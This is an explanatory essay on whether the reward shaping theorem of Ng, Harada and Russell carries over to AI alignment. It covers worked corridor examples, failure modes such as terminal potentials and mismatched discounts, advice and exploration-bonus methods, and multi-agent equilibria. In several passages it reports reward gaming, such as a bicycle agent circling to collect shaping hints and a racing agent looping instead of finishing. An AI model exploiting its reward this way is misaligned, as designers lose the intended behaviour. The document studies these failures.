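# Whether formal results on reward shaping transfer to the alignment of learned agents

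## What does the reward shaping theorem say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher total reward. The system's designer has to choose the rule that produces the reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave point out in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that this choice is often a significant part of the challenge outside simple tasks.

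An untrained agent may never earn a reward that is given only for finishing the task, so designers add smaller rewards along the way as hints, a practice called reward shaping. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the hints and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one family of added rewards never makes the wrong behaviour optimal, and that no other added reward has the same blanket guarantee.

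The result matters beyond robotics and games because it is one of the few exact statements about how changing the reward affects behaviour. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, would like more such statements. How much this one helps them depends on what it covers.

### A corridor with two squares and a goal

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function R(s, a, s') that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

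In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor with two squares, s0 and s1, and a goal G at the right-hand end. It starts in s0, where it can only move right to s1. From s1 it can move right into G, which ends the episode, or left, back to s0. Entering G earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. Moves never fail, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

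The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The reward for the first step counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on. The return is the sum of these weighted rewards over an episode. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets 0 for its first step and 1 for its second, so its return is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the corridor, the only choice is how often to go right in s1. An agent that always goes right has an expected return of 0.9 from s0. One that always turns back never reaches the goal and gets 0. One that tosses a fair coin each time it is in s1 eventually reaches the goal, with some delay, and has an expected return of about 0.756. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here is to always go right.

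The value V(s) of a state under a given policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a once, and follows the policy from then on. For the policy of always going right, V(s1) is 1 and V(s0) is 0.9. In s1, going right has an action value of 1, and going left has an action value of 0.81 because the agent then needs three steps to reach the goal instead of one. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, which in s1 is 0 for going right and −0.19 for going left.

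### Why designers add rewards, and how it goes wrong

An agent moving at random finds the goal of this corridor within a few steps. In a corridor of a thousand squares, or when controlling a robot arm with seven joints, the agent may never reach the goal, and until it does, it has no reward to distinguish one action from another. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey, lists sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning, and describes shaping as the usual remedy.

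The idea comes from animal training, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace it to B. F. Skinner's experiments of the 1930s. Parr (2024), in lecture slides titled *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Adjusting the rewards as the learner improves is less practical with a robot or an algorithm, so designers usually write the extra rewards into the reward function and leave them there.

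The best-known failure involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set an agent two problems at once, to keep the bicycle upright and to drive it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On every lap it collected the reward for the stretch that led towards the goal and paid nothing for the stretch that led back. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their own reward function was paying for this. (The story also circulates in another version, which Parr's slides give, where the culprit is a bonus for balancing. The passage from the 1998 paper blames the bonus for progress.)

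Klassen (2016), in a slide presentation of Ng and colleagues' paper under the same title, simplifies the case to a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a trip there and back gains 1. With no discounting, enough of these trips outweigh any goal reward. Parr gives a similar example from robot soccer. A designer adds a reward for getting to the ball, and the robot vibrates against it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

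The same thing happens in the corridor. Suppose the designer adds a plain bonus of 0.5 for each step from s0 to s1. The direct route to the goal is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. An agent that shuttles between s0 and s1 forever collects 0.5 on its first step, its third, its fifth and so on, and its return is

0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63.

Endless shuttling is now the optimal policy. An agent that learns to shuttle is correctly maximizing the reward it was given, so better training would only make it shuttle more reliably.

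### The theorem

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to pay for *where the agent is* and to take the payment back when it leaves. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, usually a guess at how promising the state is. The function Φ is the potential function. For every move from a state s to a state s', the designer then adds

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the original reward. This is potential-based shaping. An agent that moves to a more promising state gains, an agent that moves back loses, and the discount factor in front of Φ(s') makes the accounts balance over time.

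The first half of the theorem, sufficiency, is that potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities, original reward or potential. This property is called policy invariance.

The proof needs only a sum. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the states through which an agent passes. The shaping rewards it collects, each with its proper discount, add up to

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

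The opening bracket contributes +γΦ(x₁), and the next one contributes −γΦ(x₁). Those cancel. So do the two terms in γ²Φ(x₂), the two in γ³Φ(x₃), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle folds away and only the ends remain. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

In an endless episode, the γᵀ term goes to 0 if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In an episode that ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 at the terminal state. In both cases the total shaping reward is −Φ(x₀), which the agent's actions cannot change because it depends only on the starting state.

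The rest follows quickly. Fix any policy, good or bad. Every possible run from a state s has its return shifted by −Φ(s), so the average over runs shifts by the same amount:

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s),

where the prime marks the value under the shaped reward. The same holds if the agent's first action is a and it follows the policy afterwards, because the run still starts in s:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

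Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the Q-value of every action in a state, so it cannot change which action is best there or by how much. An action's advantage is Q minus V, and Φ(s) cancels because it is subtracted from both.

Other proofs reach the same identities. The proof in Klassen's slides starts from the Bellman equation, in which the optimal Q(s, a) equals the expected reward for the step plus γ times the best action value available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in place of Q. *Reward Shaping* uses induction backwards from the last step of an episode. Its bibliographic remarks also credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975, called the transformation method.

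Jenner and colleagues compare potential-based shaping to potential energy in physics. When a walker climbs a hill, the potential energy gained depends only on the heights at the start and finish, not on the route. A walk that returns to its starting point therefore gains none overall, even though parts of it go uphill. Potential-based shaping is the discounted version of this, with Φ as the height.

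### The corridor again

Let Φ(s1) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 at s0 and G. A step from s0 to s1 then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and a step back earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Discounted to the start at s0, a full lap earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so repeating it forever adds no shaping reward in total. The direct route earns 0.45 on the first step. The second step earns the goal reward of 1 minus the 0.5 potential of s1, which is discounted to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is 0.9, the same as without shaping.

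The next table gives the expected return from s0 for three policies under the original reward and under the two ways of shaping it.

| Policy in s1 | Original reward | Plain bonus of 0.5 | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Toss a coin | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Always turn back | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The plain bonus reverses the whole ranking, so the coin-tossing agent now earns a higher return than the agent that heads for the goal. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking. Its returns match the original returns exactly because the agent starts in a state with potential 0. If Φ(s0) were 2, all three returns would be lower by 2, and the gaps between them would stay the same.

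The theorem is stronger than its usual summary. The identity V' = V − Φ holds for every policy, so shaping preserves the policy ordering (the ranking of all policies by expected return) as well as the optimum. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this in its statement of the guarantee. Klassen and *Reward Shaping* both note that a policy slightly worse than the best under the shaped reward is therefore worse by the same amount under the original one. This matters because practical training seldom reaches the exact optimum, and a guarantee that covered only optimal policies would not establish whether a near-optimal solution to the shaped problem was also good for the original one.

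The proof does not require Φ to be well chosen, so a potential that is high in the wrong places preserves the ranking just as well as a good one. A good potential makes the consequences of an action show up in the reward sooner. The extreme case is to use the optimal value function as the potential. In the corridor, that means Φ(s0) = 0.9, Φ(s1) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. The step from s0 to s1 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, the step into the goal earns 1 − 1 = 0, and turning back in s1 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The full loss from the detour, which appears in the original reward only after two wasted steps, now appears on the step where the agent makes the mistake.

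A designer who already knew the optimal values would not need learning, so practical potentials are rough estimates of them. One of Ng and colleagues' test problems was a square grid in which the agent starts in one corner, receives a reward of −1 per step, and has to reach the opposite corner. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential also counted the flags already collected. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time, but this is an experimental finding, not part of the theorem.

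### The necessity half

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F is not potential-based, meaning that no function Φ generates it, then there are transition probabilities and an original reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only kind of added reward that avoids this failure in every MDP with the given states and actions.

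A small case shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two actions, a and b, lead from the same state to the same next state, and F gives 0.1 more for a than for b. No potential could produce this difference, because potential-based shaping depends only on the two states. Now suppose the original reward is 0.05 higher for b and the actions are otherwise alike. Shaping therefore changes the better action from b to a. Someone who knows F can always build a counterexample like this when F doesn't come from a potential. They find two ways of acting that F rewards differently in a way no potential could, then choose an original reward that is higher for the one F rewards less, but by a smaller margin.

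The converse guarantees only that a given non-potential reward does harm in some MDP, which need not be the MDP at hand. In the corridor, for example, no potential generates the plain bonus. Since Φ(G) = 0 and the step from s1 to G earns no extra reward, Φ(s1) must be 0. The step from s1 to s0 earns no extra reward either, so Φ(s0) must also be 0, and a potential that is 0 everywhere produces no bonus. Yet a plain bonus of 0.2, instead of 0.5, is harmless in this corridor, because shuttling forever is then worth about 1.05 and the direct route 1.1. If the reward at the goal is cut from 1 to 0.9, the direct route is worth only 1.01, less than shuttling. A designer who chooses 0.2 is therefore relying on a fact about the task that the theorem does not assume.

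In their abstract, Ng and colleagues say that potential-based shaping is necessary to preserve optimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". *Reward Shaping* calls this converse partial because it assumes that any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more than that. In Jenner and colleagues' example of a grid world, they know that the agent won't teleport. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse can still hold when the designer rules out certain transitions in advance. Potential-based shaping remains the only added reward that preserves the optimal policies in every case not ruled out, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions might lead to them, so that the agent could have a choice between them.

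The converse concerns only what a designer may add to a reward without knowing the environment or the underlying reward. Other changes can also preserve the optimal policies, such as multiplying the entire reward function by a positive constant or making certain changes that only make sense for particular environments.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Alignment, in the sense that matters here, means that a trained system does what the people responsible for it intended, including in circumstances they did not foresee when they trained it. The shaping literature has its own, much narrower notion of safety. Bahrpeyma writes that established theory "guarantees safety for fixed shaping signals", and what he means is that such signals preserve the optimal policies. A reader who comes to that sentence from the alignment side could take it for a far larger promise. Between the two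 notions of safety lie four separate claims:

1. The ranking of policies is the same with the added reward as without it.
2. Training with the added reward finds the same policy as training without it.
3. The trained agent behaves the same way in new situations.
4. The original reward was right to begin with.

Ng and colleagues proved the claim about ranking. The claim covers all policies for a fixed MDP and holds whether or not any agent is trained.

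The theorem therefore cannot be used to predict which policy training will find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes letting a language model supply the shaping, notes that the theorem covers which policies are optimal but not how fast an agent reaches one, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit or steer exploration away from productive states. An agent whose training stops early may end up with a different policy from the one it would have reached without shaping. Learning invariance is the stronger property that training runs the same way and ends at the same policy with or without shaping, and it needs a separate argument.

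The corridor also illustrates a different problem, which arises in new situations. Suppose two agents have trained to perfection there, but one has learned to go right and the other has learned to go towards G. They take the same action in every state of the training corridor, so each gets a return of 0.9 without shaping and 0.9 − Φ(s0) with any potential. In a mirror-image corridor with the goal on the left, the second agent walks to the goal and the first walks away from it. The theorem applies to the mirrored corridor too, so potential-based shaping would preserve the ranking of policies there. But a ranking of policies within the training corridor cannot distinguish two agents that act identically in it, so it cannot be used to tell which of them training has produced.

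Ng and colleagues take the original reward as given, so a guarantee of "the same optimal policies as before" is only as good as those policies were. Suppose the designers of the corridor wanted the agent to carry a parcel to G, but wrote a reward of 1 for entering G with or without the parcel. If fetching the parcel takes two extra steps, going straight to G is worth 0.9 and delivering the parcel is worth 0.729. A designer who notices the problem might try to repair it with a potential that is high whenever the agent holds the parcel. This fails because the agent gains a reward for picking the parcel up and loses the same amount, in discounted terms, on entering G, where the potential is 0. Going straight to G is still better by exactly 0.171. The designers need to change which policy is optimal, and potential-based shaping is the one kind of addition to the reward that never does that.

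OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went round in circles instead of completing the course. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent also circled, but it did so because of a reward they had added as a hint, and a potential-based hint would have removed the incentive. OpenAI attributes its agent's behaviour to a misspecified reward, with no hint involved. If circling was the best policy under that reward, the theorem proves that it would remain the best policy under every potential-based addition to it.

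## Which assumptions does the theorem need, and what breaks when one fails?

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies because almost everything it adds to the return cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) remains, and the guarantee holds if this remainder is the same whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't control its starting state x₀, but it often controls its final state x_T, and many failures of the guarantee occur because the agent's actions change the remainder through x_T.

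### How an episode ends

Consider a task with a single step, no discounting (γ = 1) and two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 1 and the right exit gives 0.5. The designer assigns a potential of 0 to the starting state and the left exit, but leaves a potential of 1 on the right exit. With shaping, going left earns 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and going right earns 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5, so the optimal choice changes from left to right. In an ordinary state, the agent would lose the extra 1 when it moved on, but the task ends at an exit, so the agent keeps it.

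The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to 0. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ on shaping in episodic tasks, and notes that zero is a convention that suffices. The proof requires that the leftover term not depend on the agent's actions. Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential does not meet this requirement under discounting, because γᵀΦ depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose the goal G in the two-square corridor had a potential of −2. The direct route takes two steps, so its return would fall from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.81 × (−2) = −0.72. An agent that turns back forever would still get 0, so avoiding the goal would be optimal.

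The theorem for endless tasks has no such exception. Jenner and colleagues point out that a terminal state can always be modelled as a state that loops back to itself forever. If that state has potential Φ, each loop earns a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ, and with γ below 1 the discounted rewards sum to exactly −Φ. They cancel the potential the agent gained by entering the state. Training software stops when the agent reaches the terminal state, so the agent never receives these later rewards and the potential is not cancelled.

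Time limits cause the same problem less visibly. Experimenters often cut an episode short when the agent takes too long, and the agent may then be on any square, whatever its potential. The leftover term rewards it for ending on a square with high potential. The size of this effect depends on the discount and the time limit. With γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks the leftover term to almost nothing after 10,000 steps but leaves 37% of it after 100 steps. With γ = 1, all of it remains.

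The return needs a correction at the time limit, and the right one depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the potential at the cut-off should be 0. If the limit is only a convenience and the task would otherwise continue, the learner can bootstrap, which means adding its own estimate of the last state's value to the return. In the shaped problem that value is V(x_T) − Φ(x_T), so the leftover potential cancels.

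### A discount that does not match the learner's

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, attach a condition to the shaping formula that is easy to overlook. The γ in γΦ(s') − Φ(s) must be the discount factor that the learner itself uses. A designer who thinks of shaping as a reward for progress might well leave γ out and pay Φ(s') − Φ(s). For a learner with discount γ, that payment can be split into two parts:

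Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, and the rest is a bonus for arriving in s'. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(s1) = 5, each arrival in s1 earns a bonus of 0.5, the same bonus that made endless shuttling optimal. If Φ(s1) were below about 2.1, the direct route would still be better than shuttling in this corridor, so a designer could make the mistake for a long time without noticing. If the designer's discount factor is lower than the learner's, the extra term changes sign and the agent receives a small penalty for entering promising states.

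### Potentials that change during training

Ng, Harada and Russell assumed a potential that stays fixed while the agent learns. Designers often want to revise it as they, or the agent, find out more about the task. Several researchers had already built systems that did so, without a proof, and one published opinion held that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it need not settle at all. The shaping reward becomes

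F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. Each visited state enters the sum once on arrival and once on departure. As long as both entries use the same number, they cancel, and the total is −Φ(x₀, t₀). To make the point, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents random potentials that never stabilise.

If the potential changes over time, the amount deducted when the agent leaves a state must be the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose the potential of s1 rises from 0.5 to 1 while the agent is there. The agent gained 0.9 × 0.5 on arriving, so it should lose 0.5 on leaving. A program that looks up the current value will deduct 1, and the two terms will no longer cancel.

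Bahrpeyma describes how this can happen in deep reinforcement learning, where many systems store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. If the software recomputes a stored transition's arrival term with a newer potential but not its departure term, the guarantee no longer holds. If it recomputes both terms with the current potential, each batch has valid fixed shaping, but the learner solves a series of different shaped problems. If the potential depends on the learner's own internals, such as its value estimates, the theorem covers only an enlarged problem in which those internals are part of the state. Bahrpeyma warns against treating such a result as a guarantee about the original environment.

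For some simple learning algorithms, a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as starting the agent's table of action values at Φ. Devlin and Kudenko show that no starting table can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during learning. They argue that for a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence, the difference is temporary and affects only how the agent explores.

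### The advice method that lost its guarantee

A potential describes how promising a state is, but people more often give advice about actions, such as pushing the cart left when the pole leans left. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. This form of shaping subtracts a different amount from each action's value, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

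Even then, advice can be lost when it is expressed as a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent receives no encouragement.

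Their solution was to let the expert write any bounded reward function and to have the agent work out the potential. The agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside its main one, and trains it on the *negative* of the expert's reward. The successive estimates serve as a changing potential. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −(expert's reward) + γ × (expected next Φ),

so the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) is on average equal to what the expert wrote. Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived a guarantee. According to their proof, the shaped action values differ from the original ones by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the very start. If Φ starts at 0, there is nothing to add back, and the agent can simply choose the action with the highest shaped value.

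If the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average, the agent trains on the original reward plus an arbitrary bonus, and the converse half of Ng and colleagues' theorem implies that no such method can be safe in general. The conflict between these two results should have been noticeable, but the experiments were encouraging. On a 20-by-20 grid, the expert rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. Agents that received this reward directly got worse over 100 episodes as they discovered a loop that earned them more of it. Agents that received the converted version learned faster than agents without advice. The method also did best on the cart-pole task, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All the advice in these tests was good, though, so the experiments could not show whether an agent would recover from bad advice.

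Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. (Harutyunyan is one of the co-authors.) The 2015 derivation starts the sum at time 0, so it is valid only for the first state and action the agent ever meets. Starting the sum at a later time t gives

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a),

with the current potential in place of the initial one. By then Φₜ is no longer 0, and it differs from action to action, so it can change which action looks best. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem survives because their potential changes with time but is the same for every action in a state.

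To confirm this, Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference. Agents that added Φₜ back before choosing an action found the optimal policy.

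The corrected method, however, learned more slowly than an agent with no advice when its advice came from a good expert, who rewarded moves towards the goal. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the agent's action values lagging behind the potential Φ. Good advice pushes Φ steadily further below 0, but the action values still reflect older, less negative potentials. Adding back the newest potential therefore subtracts more than the advice had added, which makes the recommended action look worse than it is.

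The proposed repair, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its main action values from the original reward only and learns Φ separately. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the advice has no influence. In the small grid, PIES reached the optimal policy despite the bad expert's advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice on both grids and on cart-pole.

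This guarantee requires the advice to disappear while enough training remains to undo any damage it caused. C determines how long the advice lasts. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose C based on the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess a value for C.

### Exploration bonuses

In tasks where reward is very rare, one of the most useful extra rewards is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, an approach known as intrinsic motivation. This bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so a potential that depends only on the current state cannot express it. Such bonuses can also fail badly. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a bonus for unpredictability left the agent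 "addicted" to a screen of flashing images.

Forbes and Roberts allow the potential to depend on anything, including the whole history, in episodes of N steps. Their condition is that, at every time step t, the expected value of the remainder from t onward, γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ, does not depend on the action the agent takes at t. If this holds, the optimal policies are unchanged.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) converts a bonus so that it meets the condition. The agent collects its bonuses as usual, and on the last step the program subtracts them all. Later rewards are discounted, so the program scales the deduction up. With discount factor γ, a bonus of 1 at the start of the episode requires a deduction of 1/γᴺ at step N, which is worth exactly −1 when discounted back to the start. The method assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it.

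Forbes and Roberts tested PBIM in DoorKey, a small grid world, with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent revisits a state within an episode. They ran 16 trials per setting. In one of the harder settings, agents with no bonus never learned the task and averaged 635 steps per episode. Agents with the raw bonus settled at 60.5 steps. Agents with a bonus converted by a version of PBIM that also subtracts the average bonus from each one settled at 51.8, in a little under 60% of the training time. The plain conversion also satisfies the theorem, so it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but agents using it failed to find an optimal policy and averaged 636 steps, no better than with no bonus.

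That gap widens in harder environments. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three existing methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents need some exploration bonus to score consistently. The baseline was random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching states that a neural network has not yet learned to predict. The three methods were PBIM, PIES and generalised reward matching (GRM), which subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. For GRM, they chose a delay of one step because short delays worked best in a series of single trial runs.

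| Method | Treatment of the bonus | Runs | Game score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Taken back on the last step | 1 per version | Never scored |
| GRM, averages subtracted | Taken back one step later | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, plain | Taken back one step later | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | Faded out by the middle of training | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPES | Adjusted only where it would mislead | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

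PBIM fails because its final deduction grows with 1/γᴺ⁻¹, where N is the number of steps in the episode. With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 1.4 for 36 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A penalty that large swamps everything else the agent could learn from. PIES did well at first, but its scores dropped as the bonus neared zero, and they never recovered. The agent seems to have needed the bonus throughout.

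Forbes and colleagues conclude that these methods are effectively unsuitable for complex environments with long episodes and difficult exploration. For PBIM, the case is strong despite the single runs, because the penalty becomes extremely large whenever episodes are long and the discount isn't very close to 1. For GRM and PIES, the evidence comes from one game, with one delay and one fading schedule, and they adapted PIES to fade the bonus itself. These results show that an agent can learn poorly even when a method has a guarantee about optimal policies, but they are too limited to rule out either method in other environments.

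Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), relies on a critic that estimates expected return separately for the game's reward and for the bonus. When an action has a negative advantage under the game's reward, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to keep the combined advantage negative. When the advantage is zero or positive, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to keep the combined advantage from becoming negative. ADOPES, the version in the table, introduces these corrections gradually because the critic's early estimates are poor.

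ADOPS lacks two advantages of potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues' guarantee requires no knowledge of the environment, but the proof for ADOPS assumes accurate value estimates and a training process that settles only on policies that pass a certain stability test. ADOPS also preserves only the optimum, so the ranking of the other policies can change. An action that is much worse than the best one under the original reward may be only slightly worse after the correction. A nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward could therefore be a poor one under the original reward, which cannot happen with potential-based shaping.

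### Hidden states and other learners

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the full state, but most agents see only part of it. A robot's camera, for example, may show only one side of a room. Shaping still preserves the ranking of policies, because the shaping rewards cancel along every sequence of states, regardless of what the agent observes. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. This is true of policies that use only the latest observation and of policies that remember earlier ones. It remains true if the designer computes Φ from information hidden from the agent, as is possible in a simulator.

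If an agent receives its past rewards as input, Φ should not depend on facts hidden from the agent. Otherwise the shaping reward reveals those facts, and the agent can follow policies that were not available to it before. Shaping still preserves the ranking of the old policies, but the best new policy may depend on information that will be missing after training.

The presence of other learners weakens the guarantee more seriously, because when several agents each pursue their own reward, there is generally no single best policy. The usual standard is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, no matter how many of the agents receive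 it. This holds because, if the others' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem, and shaping does not alter its best response.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two robots each choose one of two doorways. If they meet at the left one, both earn 2. If they meet at the right one, both earn 1, and if they miss each other they earn nothing. Both meetings are equilibria, because a robot that switches alone gets 0. A potential that is high on the way to the right-hand doorway sends both robots there early in training. Once each has learned to expect the other on the right, neither has a reason to leave. Devlin and Kudenko showed experimentally that shaping can change the joint policy in this way. They also cite earlier work in which a good potential made a better equilibrium more likely. A single agent with enough experience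 eventually recovers from misdirected exploration, but with several learners the effect can be permanent, because each one's early habits become part of the others' environment.

### What the converse rules out

Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse half of the theorem can still hold when the designer rules out some transitions in advance. Their version uses a list of the transitions that remain possible, which can be short. For example, a designer who knows that the task is a grid, but not where the walls are or how reliably the agent moves, lists only steps between neighbouring squares, a tiny fraction of all pairs of squares.

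Their framework also provides a test for whether a bonus is potential-based. If it is, any two routes of two steps each that share a start state and an end state earn the same discounted total bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues' advice, a bonus of 1 for each move right or down, fails this test. From a square in the middle of the grid, moving right and then left earns 1, but moving left and then right, which ends on the same square, earns only γ. The advice is therefore not potential-based, so there must be some environment and some original reward for which it is harmful.

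The bonus can still be harmless in a single known environment, as the bonus of 0.2 was in the corridor, and a simple bound is enough to show this in many cases. A bonus between 0 and b per step adds at most b/(1 − γ) to any policy's return, so a best policy stays best if its return exceeds every other policy's by more than that. In the corridor, always going right returns 0.9 more than always turning back, so the bound guarantees that any bonus below 0.09 is safe. To use the bound, the designer has to know the gap in returns, which requires knowing both the original reward and the transitions.

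Sometimes a bonus does little harm because it happens to reward behavior the task also requires. When Harutyunyan and colleagues added their cart-pole advice directly to the reward, the agent did much less badly than on the grid, because a loop that earns endless bonuses also keeps the pole up, which is the task. They note that some optimal policies are still lost, since a pole held perfectly upright never leans and so earns no bonus.

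Forbes and colleagues prove that every nontrivial environment has safe bonuses that no potential can produce. This does not contradict Jenner and colleagues, whose result concerns a bonus that the designer fixes in advance for every environment on the list and every original reward. ADOPS computes its corrections from estimates of what actions are worth in the environment where the agent is training, so the resulting bonuses are not guaranteed to be safe in a different environment.

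## Does an unchanged optimum mean an unchanged learned policy?

A bonus can satisfy the theorem and still ruin training, as it did for Forbes and Roberts's DoorKey agents. In two idealised settings, we can work out exactly how shaping affects learning. Real training differs from those settings in a few specific ways, and these differences cause both the benefit and the harm of shaping.

### A value table that starts at Φ

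Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s', the algorithm moves the entry Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards the target r + γ max Q(s', a'), which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the best next action.

Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The shaped learner receives a potential-based reward in addition to the original one, and its table starts at Q₀(s, a). The unshaped learner receives only the original reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both learners have the same experiences, their tables always change by the same amounts.

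The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes have been equal so far, so that each entry of the unshaped learner is still the shaped learner's entry Q(s, a) plus Φ(s). On the next step, the gap between target and entry for the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

and for the unshaped learner it is

r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

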